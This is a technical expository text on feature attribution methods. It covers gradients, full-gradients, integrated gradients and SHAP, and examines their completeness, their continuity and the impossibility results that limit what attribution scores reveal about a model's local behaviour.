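Scores that are constant within each linear region of a model can be useful even if they don't add up to the model's output. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) proves that gradients are informative about bounded piecewise-linear functions when the reader knows where the regions are. One gradient then gives the slopes throughout a region, leaving only the region's constant term $b$ unknown.

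#### Recovering the output from the scores

Srinivas and Fleuret therefore use a broader definition of completeness. A method is complete in their sense if there is one recovery rule $R$, the same for all models, such that

$$R(\phi(x), x) = f(x).$$

With a baseline $x'$, $R$ may also use $x'$ and the scores at $x'$, and it must return $f(x) - f(x')$. For example, $R$ could add up the scores, or multiply each score by its input and then add up the products.

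They prove by counting that weak dependence is impossible even with this definition. With $D$ features, the model in a region has $D+1$ parameters ($D$ weights and one constant), but the explanation has only $D$ numbers. Two different sets of parameters must therefore have the same scores. At every $x$ in the region, the recovery rule gets the same information for both models, so it returns the same output. But two linear functions that agree throughout an open region have the same weights and constant, which contradicts the parameters being different.

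Srinivas and Fleuret conclude that two models share the same scores because there are more numbers to recover than scores. This inference needs an assumption they do not state, because a single real number can store two others if their digits alternate. For example, a weight of 0.314 and a constant of 0.271 combine into 0.321741, and taking every other digit recovers each of them. A method could report the first $D-1$ weights unchanged and combine the last weight and the constant into the final score in this way. These scores would be constant in each region and allow perfect recovery of the weights and the constant, so the theorem is false as printed.

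The claim becomes true if the scores must depend continuously on the parameters. The packed score does not. With a constant of 0, raising the weight from 0.4999 to 0.5 moves the score from about 0.409 to 0.5, and the jump stays about the same size if more nines are added to 0.4999.

In the repaired proof for one feature, $S(w,b)$ is a continuous score, and the parameters move halfway round a circle from $(w,b)$ to $(-w,-b)$. The difference $S(w,b) - S(-w,-b)$ ends at the negative of its starting value, so it is zero somewhere on the way. At that point the model $wx + b$ and its negative have the same score, so no rule can recover both outputs from the score. For instance, the gradient is 0 for both constant models 5 and −5. The Borsuk–Ulam theorem extends the argument to any number of features. The argument also covers a baseline if the model is held at zero around the baseline and varied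 only in a separate region around $x$.

Continuity is a mild requirement for an explanation that people have to read. It is also a form of robustness, because it means a small change to the model's parameters in a region causes only a small change in the scores.

The gradient is enough in two cases. The first is when $x$ and the baseline lie in the same region, because the constant cancels and $f(x) - f(x') = w \cdot (x - x')$. The second is when a ReLU network has no bias terms, the constants that a network adds at each layer. Multiplying the input of such a network by any $k > 0$ multiplies the output by $k$, and differentiating $f(kx) = kf(x)$ with respect to $k$ at $k=1$ gives $f(x) = \nabla f(x) \cdot x$. The gradient is also constant along the line from zero to $x$, so integrated gradients with a zero baseline needs only one gradient. *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks*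 (2021) trains image networks without biases and compares this one-gradient calculation with the full integrated gradients calculation.

### Three inputs in the same region

Srinivas and Fleuret illustrate the conflict with a two-feature function:

$$f(x_1, x_2) = \begin{cases} x_1 + 3x_2 & \text{if } x_1, x_2 \le 1,\\ 3x_1 + x_2 & \text{if } x_1, x_2 > 1,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

With baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(a,a)$, where $a > 1$, the path runs along the diagonal and crosses from one formula to the other at $(1,1)$. The slope for $x_1$ is 1 up to that point and 3 afterwards, so its score is $1 + 3(a-1) = 3a - 2$. The slope for $x_2$ is 3 and then 1, so its score is $3 + (a-1) = a + 2$.

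| Input | Output | Gradient | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 1.5) | 6 | (3, 1) | (2.5, 3.5) |
| (2, 2) | 8 | (3, 1) | (4, 4) |
| (4, 4) | 16 | (3, 1) | (10, 6) |

The same linear formula applies at all three inputs, and the output is always three times as sensitive to $x_1$ as to $x_2$. But integrated gradients ranks $x_2$ higher at the first input, ties the two at the second, and ranks $x_1$ higher at the third.

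This function jumps away from the diagonal. At $(2, 1.01)$ it is 7.01 and at $(2, 1)$ it is 0, so no ReLU network computes it. The example doesn't depend on the jumps, though. The continuous function

$$x_1 + 3x_2 + 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - 1)$$

has the same outputs, gradients and integrated-gradients scores at all three inputs.

Srinivas and Fleuret call the scores at $(1.5,1.5)$ and $(2,2)$ counter-intuitive. The continuous version weakens that objection because it is a sum of one function of $x_1$ and one function of $x_2$, so the features have no joint effect to divide between them. As each feature goes from 0 to 1.5, the first adds 2.5 to the output and the second adds 3.5. The scores are wrong only if they are read as sensitivities at the input.

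### Scoring the biases as well

If $D$ numbers are too few, an explanation can use more. Srinivas and Fleuret treat every bias in a ReLU network as a weight on an extra input that always equals 1. The enlarged network has no biases, so the formula for such networks applies:

$$f(x) = \nabla_x f(x) \cdot x + \nabla_b f(x) \cdot b,$$

where $b$ now lists all the biases. Their full-gradient explanation consists of the ordinary gradient together with a score for each bias, its derivative times its value. Both parts are constant within each linear region, and together with $x$ they recover the output exactly.

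In the continuous example, both ReLUs have a bias of −1. Where $x_1$ and $x_2$ exceed 1, the gradient is $(3,1)$ and the bias scores are −2 and 2. These four numbers are the same at all three inputs in the table. For $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$ at $x = 2$, the gradient is 0, and the bias scores are 1 outside the ReLU and 0 inside it. The full-gradient therefore accounts for the output of 1 without a baseline, and attributes none of it to $x$.

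Full-gradients are no more robust than gradients at the borders between regions. When $x_1$ passes 1 in the continuous example, its gradient jumps from 1 to 3 and a bias score jumps from 0 to −2.

The bias scores can also differ between two networks that compute the same function. For example, $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$ equals $x - \mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)$ for every $x$. At $x = 0.5$ the gradient is 1 in both versions, but the first has bias scores of 1 and −1 and the second has a single bias score of 0. Sundararajan and colleagues rule out such differences with an axiom called implementation invariance.

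Another drawback is the number of scores. In a convolutional network, every filter yields a whole map of bias scores, and VGG-16, which Srinivas and Fleuret used in their ImageNet experiments, has 4,224 filters. It is also hard to see what a loan applicant could do with a score for a bias deep inside the bank's network.

For images, Srinivas and Fleuret combine the maps into one, which they call FullGrad. They take absolute values, rescale each map, enlarge it to the image's size and add the results. The practical version also drops the biases of fully connected layers, according to the technical review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024). FullGrad again gives each pixel one score, so the impossibility theorem applies to it, as Srinivas and Fleuret acknowledge.

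FullGrad still did well in the paper's tests. Blacking out the pixels it ranked lowest changed the output less than it did with any competing method. But the version without absolute values was better at turning a handwritten 8 into a 3 by removing pixels, because that task depends on the signs of the scores. The paper recommends choosing how to combine the maps based on the application.

#### Networks that multiply

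The full-gradient formula relies on the network being piecewise linear. Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, also multiply and divide quantities that depend on the input. Mehri, Soleymani Baghshah and Pilehvar (2024) show in *LibraGrad* that these operations can stop gradient-times-input scores from adding up to the output. For the product $x \cdot x$, the derivative times the input is $2x^2$, twice the output. For $x_1/x_2$ at $(6,2)$, the gradient is $(0.5, -1.5)$, so the scores are $3$ and $-3$, which sum to 0, although the output is 3.

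Srinivas and Fleuret proposed counting whatever part of the output the gradient does not account for as an "implicit bias". The scores then add up to the output by definition, but in a smooth network the implicit biases change with the input, so the scores are no longer constant in any region.

Mehri and colleagues instead change how they compute the gradient, without changing the model's predictions. They halve the gradient through products of two branches and treat attention weights and denominators as constants. On a vision transformer, this correction raised the average score of a FullGrad variant in a deletion test from 48.1 to 62.8, compared with 26.9 for random scores. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses the same halving for the gated layers of language models, where attributions would otherwise double.

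The corrected scores add up to the model's output, but they are no longer derivatives of the deployed model. Halving the gradient of $x^2$ gives $x$, while the slope is $2x$. Holding attention weights constant leaves out any effect an input has by changing those weights.

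## What complete and linear scores reveal near an input

A doctor can't conclude from a high score on one patch of an X-ray that darkening the patch slightly would lower the model's output, even if the scores are complete. Complete scores compare the image with a baseline that may look nothing like it. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that if a method is both complete and linear, as IG and the interventional version of SHAP are, then for some questions about the model near $x$, using its scores is no better than guessing at random. Fidelity here means that someone who sees only the scores can answer such a question correctly.

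### The theorem

The user picks a feature $j$, a radius $\delta$ and two competing descriptions of how the output behaves as feature $j$ moves within $\delta$ of $x_j$ with the other features fixed. For example, an engineer worried about a watermark might want to tell "flat" from "rising". Let $\mathcal{F}$ be the class of models that the user considers possible, $\mathcal{F}_0$ the models in $\mathcal{F}$ that fit the first description, and $\mathcal{F}_1$ those that fit the second.

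The user's decision rule is a test $h$, which takes the scores and returns the probability of answering "second description". Its specificity and sensitivity are its worst chances of being right on the two sets:

$$\mathrm{Spec}(h) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{F}_0} \big[1 - h(\phi(f,x))\big], \qquad \mathrm{Sens}(h) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{F}_1} h(\phi(f,x)),$$

where $\phi(f,x)$ stands for the scores, since the model now varies. For every complete and linear method and every test,

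$$\mathrm{Spec}(h) + \mathrm{Sens}(h) \le 1.$$

A user who ignores the scores and answers "second description" with probability $p$ has sensitivity $p$ and specificity $1-p$, which add up to 1. No test based on the scores can achieve a higher sum, even if it uses all $d$ scores and unlimited computing power.

The theorem needs the baseline to have some weight outside the neighbourhood:

$$P_{X \sim \mu}\big(|X_j - x_j| > \delta\big) > 0.$$

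It also needs a class of models rich enough to keep its behaviour near $x$ and bend elsewhere. Let $g_0$ and $g_1$ be functions of feature $j$ alone, one fitting each description, and let

$$r(z) = \max(0, |z - x_j| - \delta),$$

which is zero inside the neighbourhood and climbs in a straight line on either side of it. Bilodeau and colleagues assume that the class contains enough piecewise-linear extensions of the local behaviour. For the proof below, it is enough that $g_0(z_j) + t\,r(z_j)$ and $g_1(z_j) + t\,r(z_j)$ belong to $\mathcal{F}$ for every number $t$. Neural networks meet this condition easily, since two ReLU units are enough to build $r$.

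### One feature and one baseline point

With a single feature, completeness fixes the score at $f(x) - f(x')$. For the input $x = 2$ and baseline $x' = 0$, the model $\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)$ gets a score of 1, because it stays at 0 until $x = 1$ and then rises with slope 1. The model $g$ from the discussion of completeness also goes from 0 at the baseline to 1 at $x = 2$, so it gets the same score even though it is falling at $x = 2$.

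A test that uses only the score cannot distinguish the two models, because the score is 1 for both. If the test returns "rising" with probability $p$ at that score, it is correct with probability $p$ for one model and $1-p$ for the other. Its sensitivity is therefore at most $p$ and its specificity at most $1-p$.

Adding $c\,\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$ to either model raises its output at 0 by $c$ and doesn't change its output above $x = 1$, so the score changes from 1 to $1-c$. Any score is therefore compatible with any slope at $x = 2$. Knowing the output as well would not help the user, because $f(2) = 1$ in every case.

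### Several features

For an additive model $f(z) = \sum_i f_i(z_i)$, linearity makes feature $j$'s score depend only on $f_j$, $x_j$ and the baseline for that feature. To find out what the score is, set all the other functions to zero. Completeness then gives

$$\phi_j(f,x) = f_j(x_j) - \mathbb{E}[f_j(X_j)].$$

A complete and linear method could add a fixed constant to each score, as long as the constants sum to zero. The constants would be the same for every model, so they would give no information about any particular one. Apart from these constants, all complete and linear methods give the same scores on additive models, so if one method fails on such a model, they all do.

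Now let $f_j = g_k + t\,r$, with $k$ equal to 0 or 1. Since $r(x_j) = 0$, the score is

$$g_k(x_j) - \mathbb{E}[g_k(X_j)] - t\,m, \qquad m = \mathbb{E}[r(X_j)].$$

The baseline assumption makes $m$ positive, so if the averages are finite, we can get any score by choosing $t$. We choose one $t$ for $g_0$ and another for $g_1$ so that the two scores are equal, and set the functions of all other features to zero in both models. The two models then have the same score for every feature but fit opposite descriptions, and the argument about $p$ completes the proof.

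The theorem still holds when the class also includes non-additive models, such as most real networks, because specificity and sensitivity are worst cases over the class and adding models cannot raise them. A more serious restriction is that the theorem doesn't cover conditional SHAP unless the features are independent under the baseline.

### Dropping the assumptions

Completeness and linearity are compatible, since IG has both. The theorem is about what follows from having both, and it depends on each assumption.

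Suppose the baseline lies inside the neighbourhood, say $x = 2$, $x' = 1.8$ and $\delta = 0.5$. A model that rises throughout the neighbourhood has $f(2) > f(1.8)$, so the sign of the score always gives the direction. But the baseline assumption is sufficient but not necessary. If a feature has the same value in the baseline and the input, its score is zero for every additive model, whatever the slope. With an all-black baseline, IG gives every black pixel a score of zero, even if the model relies on that pixel being black.

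The scores can also be informative when the class of models is narrower. For a linear model, feature $j$'s score is $w_j(x_j - \mathbb{E}[X_j])$, so a user who knows the model is linear can divide by $x_j - \mathbb{E}[X_j]$ to recover the weight $w_j$ exactly, unless that difference is zero.

Without linearity, a complete method can reveal local information. For example, a method could score every feature except the last by its partial derivative, and give the last feature whatever score makes the total correct. This method is complete and reveals $d-1$ slopes exactly. Nobody would recommend it, because the last score is a meaningless remainder, but it shows that with several features, completeness alone doesn't prevent a user from learning about the model's local behavior.

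Without the completeness requirement, the gradient is an allowed method, and it is linear in the additive sense. A user who wants to know whether the $j$-th partial derivative is positive can read the answer directly from the gradient. Bilodeau and colleagues also note that a method that uses only the model's behavior near $x$ can succeed at local questions on which SHAP and IG fail. How far from $x$ the gradient's answer holds depends on the curvature. If the curvature is at most $H$, Taylor's theorem guarantees that the gradient predicts the right sign for a step of length $\delta$ whenever the slope exceeds $H\delta/2$ in size.

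### Behaviour far from the input

The proof never compares the scores at two inputs or assumes that they are continuous in $x$, let alone Lipschitz, so the theorem is not a trade-off with input robustness. A complete and linear method can't avoid the failure by letting its scores change more abruptly, and it can fail even when its scores are quite stable. For example, on $\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)$ with baseline 0, the IG score equals the model's output and changes at most as fast as the input.

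These methods are not robust to changes in the model far from $x$. If two models agree throughout the neighbourhood and differ by $t\,r$ outside it, their scores differ by $tm$. A complete method has this problem even if it is not linear. Its scores must add up to the difference between the model's outputs at $x$ and at the baseline, so changing the output at a distant baseline must change the scores, even if the model stays the same near $x$.

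How much this matters depends on the baseline. Suppose a bank has an additive model and revises it only for incomes above £200,000, where it lowers the output by 0.5. If 1 percent of the applicants in the baseline earn that much, the baseline's average output falls by 0.005, and the income score of an applicant on £30,000 rises by 0.005, which is probably too little to notice. If the baseline is instead a single applicant on £250,000, the same revision raises the score by 0.5. This example supports Sarpong and Commey's argument that an applied paper which reports attributions without stating its baseline has reported an underdetermined quantity.

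### Limits on the model

One might hope that the theorem relies on wild models, and that a limit on slopes would restore the scores' meaning. It doesn't. Take

$$|x-1| \qquad \text{and} \qquad 2 - |x-1|.$$

Neither model has a slope above 1 in absolute value. Both output 1 at $x = 0$ and at $x = 2$, so with baseline 0 both get the score 0 at $x = 2$, where one has slope 1 and the other has slope $-1$. More generally, if the baseline is a single point at distance $D$ from the input and models in the class have slopes of at most $L$ in absolute value, a rising model and a falling model with equal scores exist whenever $D \ge 2\delta$.

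The slope limit gives extreme scores some meaning. With $L = 1$, $D = 2$ and $\delta = 0.1$, a model whose output falls throughout the neighbourhood can rise over only 1.9 units of distance, so its score stays below 1.9. A score of 1.95 therefore shows that the output doesn't fall throughout the neighbourhood. One such score doesn't improve sensitivity or specificity, because both are worst-case measures.

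Limiting curvature is more effective. If the slope at $x$ is $s > 0$ and the curvature is at most $H$, the slope at a point $u$ away from $x$ is at least $s - Hu$. Adding this up over the distance $D$ to a baseline below $x$ gives a score of at least

$$sD - \frac{HD^2}{2},$$

which is positive whenever $s > HD/2$. The gradient's condition for a step of length $\delta$ has the same form with $\delta$ in place of $D$. For $H = 1$, $D = 2$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the complete score is sure to have the right sign only for slopes above 1, and the gradient for slopes above 0.05. The user who relies on complete scores has to trust that the model is nearly straight all the way to the baseline.

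Bounding the model's outputs helps only when nearly all of the baseline lies inside the neighbourhood. If outputs stay between 0 and 1 and a share $q$ of the baseline lies outside the neighbourhood, the model's behaviour there can change the score by at most $q$. For a credit model whose baseline is the whole training set, with a neighbourhood of a few hundred pounds, $q$ is close to 1.

#### A Lipschitz model with misleading SHAP scores

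Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds*, reach a similar verdict by another route. They call a feature relevant if it belongs to some minimal set of features whose values, once fixed, keep the output within a small tolerance whatever the other features do. One member of their family of examples takes two features between 0 and 2, spread evenly and independently, and can be written as

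$$f(x_1,x_2) = x_1 + (x_1 - 1)\cdot\begin{cases} 7\max(0, x_2 - 1) & \text{if } x_1 < 1,\\ \min(1, 2 - x_2) & \text{if } x_1 \ge 1.\end{cases}$$

When $x_1 = 1$ the output is 1 for every $x_2$. At the input $(1,1)$, therefore, the first feature is relevant and the second is not. The expected output is 3/4 when neither feature is known, 1 when only the first is known, 5/4 when only the second is, and 1 when both are. The SHAP score of the first feature is

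$$\tfrac12\big(1 - \tfrac34\big) + \tfrac12\big(1 - \tfrac54\big) = 0,$$

and the score of the second is $\tfrac12(\tfrac54 - \tfrac34) + \tfrac12(1-1) = \tfrac14$. All of the credit goes to the feature that makes no difference.

The scores also describe the slopes incorrectly. At $(1,1)$, the output rises with $x_1$ at a rate of 1 on one side and 2 on the other, and doesn't respond to $x_2$. The first feature's score is zero because of the function's behavior elsewhere on the square, where the slope in $x_1$ reaches 8. The function is continuous and Lipschitz, and Létoffé and colleagues sketch how to round its corners to give it any number of derivatives.

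This result is weaker than the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues, because it concerns what SHAP scores appear to mean, not everything that a clever reader could infer from them. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) nevertheless argues from such examples that the most significant conclusions of the many publications that build on SHAP should be reassessed. I would not draw that conclusion, because the examples prove that a well-behaved model can have misleading scores, but not that any particular publication used a model that does.

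### What the reader already knows

Narrowing the class of models can turn useless scores into useful ones. Günther and colleagues, in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, put this dependence into their definition. Their reader knows that $f$ belongs to a class $\mathcal{F}$ and also knows the output $f(x)$. The models still possible before and after seeing the explanation are

$$\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}} = \{g \in \mathcal{F} : g(x) = f(x)\}, \qquad \mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}} = \{g \in \mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}} : \phi(g,x) = \phi(f,x)\}.$$

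The explanation is informative if $\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}$ has a strictly smaller Rademacher complexity, a standard measure of how well a set of functions can fit random labels:

$$R_n(\mathcal{G}) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sup_{g \in \mathcal{G}} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \sigma_i\, g(X_i)\Big],$$

where the $X_i$ are random inputs and each $\sigma_i$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. Ruling out a few models is not enough. For decision trees of depth three, a gradient of zero excludes only the trees that have a boundary exactly at $x$, and the remaining trees fit random labels as well as before.

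By this standard, the gradient is uninformative on the class of all differentiable functions with outputs between −1 and 1. The proof takes the function that best fits the random labels and alters it near $x$ until its gradient there matches the explanation. The altered region is too small to contain any of the $n$ inputs, so the fit doesn't change. The same argument works for functions that stay within a small distance of a straight line, such as the rippled line. It still works if the slope is bounded, but it fails if the rate at which the slope changes is bounded too, and the gradient then becomes informative. This agrees with the calculation above, where a slope limit left complete scores ambiguous and a curvature limit helped.

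SHAP needs a different proof because its scores depend on averages over much of the data, so a tiny change to the model around $x$ hardly affects them. Apart from the overall average output, the interventional scores at $x$ depend only on the model's outputs at inputs that share at least one feature value with $x$. A decision tree of unlimited depth can give each of the $n$ random inputs its own tiny leaf, containing no inputs that share a feature value with $x$, and use the rest of the tree to produce the required scores. SHAP is therefore uninformative on deep trees.

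On trees of depth at most $K$, the scores are informative once $n$ is large enough. A tree that uses all $2^K$ leaves to fit the labels can adjust its average output only slightly, and by completeness the scores and the output at $x$ determine that average.

Günther and colleagues and Bilodeau and colleagues seem to disagree about the gradient because they ask different questions. Bilodeau and colleagues ask about the model near $x$, and for differentiable functions the gradient shows perfectly whether the model is rising or falling at $x$. Günther and colleagues use Rademacher complexity, which concerns predictions at inputs drawn from the whole distribution. By that measure the gradient is uninformative, because the class of differentiable functions is so large that the slope at one point gives no information about those predictions.

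Interventional SHAP has a further weakness when features are correlated. Günther and colleagues consider two features that are always equal in the data. SHAP still evaluates the model at combinations where they differ, which never occur in real data. Changing the model's outputs at those combinations can change the scores without changing any prediction on real data. This makes SHAP uninformative for the class of functions they study, which are piecewise constant on a grid and have average output zero.

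#### Stability as information

Robustness can make an explanation more faithful in this framework. Günther and colleagues define a locally stable explanation as the scores together with a radius and a guarantee that the scores are $\ell$-Lipschitz within that radius of $x$. The gradient alone is not informative on the class of differentiable functions with bounded slope, because it doesn't limit the model's curvature around $x$. Locally stable gradients are informative on this class because the Lipschitz guarantee provides that limit.

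*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) states a similar theorem for SHAP and points out that its guarantee can't be taken for granted, because SHAP values, like any complete scores, can be stable only where the model is. In the paper's medical example, the SHAP value for age was positive for some of the 50 most similar patients and negative for others, including patients of almost the same age.

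Even with a stability guarantee, the user can't tell whether the model's output rises or falls as $x$ increases. With baseline 0, the complete scores for $|x-1|$ and $2 - |x-1|$ are both 1-Lipschitz near $x = 2$. The two models also have the same score at $x = 2$, although the first is rising there and the second is falling. The guarantee is informative because it excludes models that change faster than this, but an applicant still can't tell from it or the score whether to raise or lower $x$.

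A method's stability is evidence about a model only if the method could have been unstable. SmoothGrad, for example, is stable by construction on every model with bounded slopes, so its stability can't distinguish one such model from another.

### Scores at more than one input

The theorem gives the user one vector of scores. An obvious reply is that a careful analyst would look at several, and for additive models this reply is completely successful. The unknown baseline average cancels when one subtracts the scores at two inputs:

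$$\phi_j(f,y) - \phi_j(f,x) = f_j(y_j) - f_j(x_j).$$

Plotting feature $j$'s score against the feature's value gives the graph of $f_j$, shifted up or down. The two V-shaped models have scores of 0.1 and −0.1 at $x = 2.1$, so the score at that point is enough to determine the direction.

Such dependence plots are common in practice, and *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* recommends them over single SHAP values. It also warns that they can mislead when the model isn't additive, even if the scores are stable. A small example shows how badly. Let

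$$f(x_1,x_2) = x_1(3 - 4x_2)$$

with baseline $(0,0)$. For an input with $x_2 = 1$ the output is $-x_1$, so raising $x_1$ lowers it. The Shapley value of the first feature averages the effect of $x_1$ with $x_2$ at its baseline value, which is $3x_1$, and the effect with $x_2 = 1$, which is $-x_1$. The score is therefore $x_1$. IG returns the same number. A plot of the score against $x_1$, with $x_2$ held at 1, is a perfectly straight rising line, and the model falls all along it.

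An analyst could catch the error by adding the two scores. The second feature's score is $-2x_1$, so the total is $-x_1$, which by completeness equals the change in the model's output. But anyone who can compute SHAP values can look at the output directly.

### Random polynomials and trained networks

Worst cases don't show how often the scores mislead on ordinary models. The random polynomials $ax^n - x$ were a first attempt to find out, and for a baseline with mean zero, their error range of 25 to 50 percent comes from two thresholds on $a$. The slope at $x = 1$ is $na - 1$, which is positive when $a > 1/n$. The score is $a(1-m) - 1$, where $m$ is the average of $X^n$ under the baseline, and it is positive only when $a > 1/(1-m)$. The signs disagree for every $a$ between the two thresholds. When $n \ge 2$ and $m$ is between 1/2 and 1, this gap always includes the numbers from 1/2 to 2,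 where a standard normal variable falls 28.6 percent of the time. The gap never includes a negative number, so the signs disagree at most half the time.

The 31 percent error rate in the quadratic case with an evenly spread baseline is essentially no better than guessing. The slope in that case is negative 69 percent of the time, so a user who always answers "falling" without looking at the score has the same error rate to within a hundredth of a percentage point.

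The polynomial result, however, depends on taking the sign of the score at face value. A user who knows $n$ and the baseline can recover $a = (\phi + 1)/(1-m)$ from the score and then compute the slope exactly. The result shows that a common way of reading scores fails on a whole family of simple models, but it doesn't extend the theorem's conclusion about all possible tests to typical models.

The experiments are better evidence about how these methods perform in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets, and checked how well attribution scores could answer questions about what the networks do. They plotted the results as ROC curves, which show the rate of correct "yes" answers against the rate of false ones as the threshold for answering "yes" changes. The curves for SHAP and IG stayed close to the diagonal, which is what guessing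 would produce. So the methods can fail on ordinarily trained networks, not just on models built to make them fail. However, an ROC curve assumes that the user applies a threshold to a score, and a more elaborate method that combines all the scores might do better.

Despite these results, SHAP and IG can be useful for some purposes. Both did well when Han and colleagues set features to zero, a large change towards the baseline of the kind that complete scores are built to account for.

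### Asking the model directly

Based on the theorem, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what you want to know and then evaluating the model repeatedly to find out, which requires no attribution scores.

Suppose a user wants to know whether some allowed change to $k$ features brings the output up to a threshold. Each feature may vary over a range of width $w$. The user tries $n$ random inputs from this box and answers "yes" if one of them reaches the threshold. A "yes" is never wrong, so the specificity is 1. For the sensitivity, suppose that the best input in the box beats the threshold by $\varepsilon$, and that the output changes by at most $L$ times the largest change in any one feature. Every input within $\varepsilon/L$ of the best one, in each feature, then reaches the threshold as well. If the best input is at least that far from the edges of the box, a single random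 try succeeds with probability at least $(2\varepsilon/(Lw))^k$, and so

$$\mathrm{Sens} \;\ge\; 1 - \Big[1 - \Big(\frac{2\varepsilon}{Lw}\Big)^k\Big]^n.$$

With ten features and $2\varepsilon/(Lw) = 0.4$, reaching 90 percent sensitivity takes about 22,000 evaluations, close to the roughly 20,000 that Bilodeau and colleagues give for an example. With three features it takes 35. For a single feature, evenly spaced inputs are more efficient than random search, because three of them are certain to find the effect.

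The printed formula underestimates the number of evaluations needed when the best input is at a corner of the box, as it will be if the output keeps rising with every feature. Only half of the successful range along each feature then lies inside the box, so the fraction 0.4 drops to 0.2. For ten features, this multiplies the number of evaluations by 1,024, to about 22.5 million. A sensible user would also try the corners, which adds only 1,024 evaluations, but a best input on an edge or face can still take many evaluations to find.

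Attribution scores can also take many model evaluations to compute. Exact interventional Shapley values for ten features involve 1,024 sets of known features. With 100 inputs in the baseline, that requires about 102,000 evaluations, and the resulting scores may not answer the question.

Direct testing requires a precise question, and many users of these methods don't have one. Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had worked with explanation methods, 71 percent of whom had used feature attribution. When asked about their difficulties, 44 percent said they did not know how to check the quality of an explanation. About a quarter had either not evaluated faithfulness or assumed it.

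It also requires access to the model, which a rejected applicant lacks. Applicants could pool their decisions and explanations, or give them to a consumer group, to check whether the explanations fit the decisions. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, studied how much data such an audit needs. In their framework, a local explanation is a region around $x$ together with a simple classifier meant to imitate the model there. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME fit this form, but SHAP does not, because it is unclear what region a SHAP score describes. The auditor sees random inputs with their decisions and explanations, and tries to estimate the fraction of inputs for which the simple classifier disagrees with the model on more than a tolerated share of the region.

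Only inputs that land inside a region can test its explanation, so the smaller the regions, the more data the auditor needs. If inputs are spread evenly across ten features, a region that covers a tenth of each feature's range contains one input in ten billion. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove lower bounds of this kind on the data needed by any auditor who cannot choose the inputs. They conclude that in high dimensions a collective of users can never carry out the audit, and that a third party with more access to the model has to do it.

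## Continuity in Shapley values and path methods

In this section, fidelity means completeness, and robustness means continuity in the input or a small Lipschitz constant. Integrated gradients (IG) and SHAP with a single baseline input are both complete and linear, so the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues limits what either can reveal near an input. They differ in robustness. On one continuous model with two features, a tiny change in the input shifts all of IG's credit from one feature to the other, while the SHAP scores hardly change.

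"Continuity" can refer to two properties. Continuity in the input is the weakest form of input robustness. Continuity in the model means that similar models get similar attribution scores on the same input. The uniqueness proofs for IG rely on continuity in the model, which does not prevent the scores from jumping when the input changes.

### Similar models, similar scores

The baseline Shapley value gives every unknown feature its baseline value. For a set $S$ of known features, let

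$$v(S) = f(x_S, x'_{\bar S})$$

be the output when the features in $S$ have their values from $x$ and the others have their values from $x'$. With $d$ features there are $2^d$ such outputs, one for each corner of the box between $x'$ and $x$. A feature's score is a weighted average of its marginal contributions $v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)$.

Suppose two models differ by at most $\varepsilon$ at every corner. Each marginal contribution is a difference of two outputs, so it differs by at most $2\varepsilon$ between the models. The weights add up to 1, so each score also differs by at most $2\varepsilon$. The formula alone therefore guarantees that the scores are continuous in the model.

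Shapley's uniqueness theorem doesn't need a continuity axiom either, because its proof doesn't involve limits. Its axioms are completeness, additivity (the scores for a sum of two games are the sums of the scores), symmetry between interchangeable features, and the dummy axiom, which gives zero to a feature that never changes the output. Take a game that has value $c$ when every feature in a set $T$ is present and 0 otherwise. The features outside $T$ are dummies and those inside are interchangeable, so each feature in $T$ gets $c/|T|$. Every game with $d$ features and $v(\emptyset) = 0$ is a sum of at most $2^d - 1$ such games, so additivity determines its scores.

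IG is continuous in the model only if "similar" refers to slopes. If the partial derivatives of two models differ by at most $\varepsilon$ along the line from the baseline to the input, feature $i$'s IG score differs by at most $\varepsilon|x_i - x'_i|$. Similar outputs are not enough. Adding

$$0.01\,\sin\big(10{,}000\,(x_1 - x_2)\big)$$

to a model changes no output by more than 0.01. With baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1,1)$, however, the line runs along the diagonal, where this term has slopes of 100 and −100. The IG scores therefore change by 100 and −100, while the baseline Shapley scores change by at most 0.02.

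Lin, Covert and Lee, in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, also compare the Shapley value with other ways of turning the $2^d$ outputs into scores. They treat the outputs as a vector and measure the most the scores can move, in Euclidean distance, per unit of change in that vector. With ten features, this figure is about 0.06 for the Banzhaf value, which weights all marginal contributions of a feature equally, 0.45 for the Shapley value, and 3.3 for leave-one-out, which removes one feature at a time from the full input. The Banzhaf value and leave-one-out are not complete. Among complete rules whose scores stay within the range of each feature's marginal contributions, the Shapley value has the lowest figure and none exceeds 2. Completeness therefore excludes both the most and the least stable rules of this kind.

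### From polynomials to all smooth functions

The axioms behind IG come from economics. There, $f(x)$ is the cost of producing the quantities $x_1, \dots, x_d$ of several goods, with $f(0) = 0$, and a pricing rule sets a price per unit for each good. Price times quantity is the good's share of the cost, which corresponds to an attribution score. Aumann and Shapley had extended the Shapley value to games with infinitely many players in 1974. Applied to costs, their theory gives each good the price

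$$P_i(f, x) = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(tx)\,dt,$$

the average marginal cost as production grows from zero to $x$ in fixed proportions. Multiplying by $x_i$ gives the IG score with baseline 0. Billera, Heath and Raanan proposed these prices for telephone bills, and Cornell University adopted them for its internal billing.

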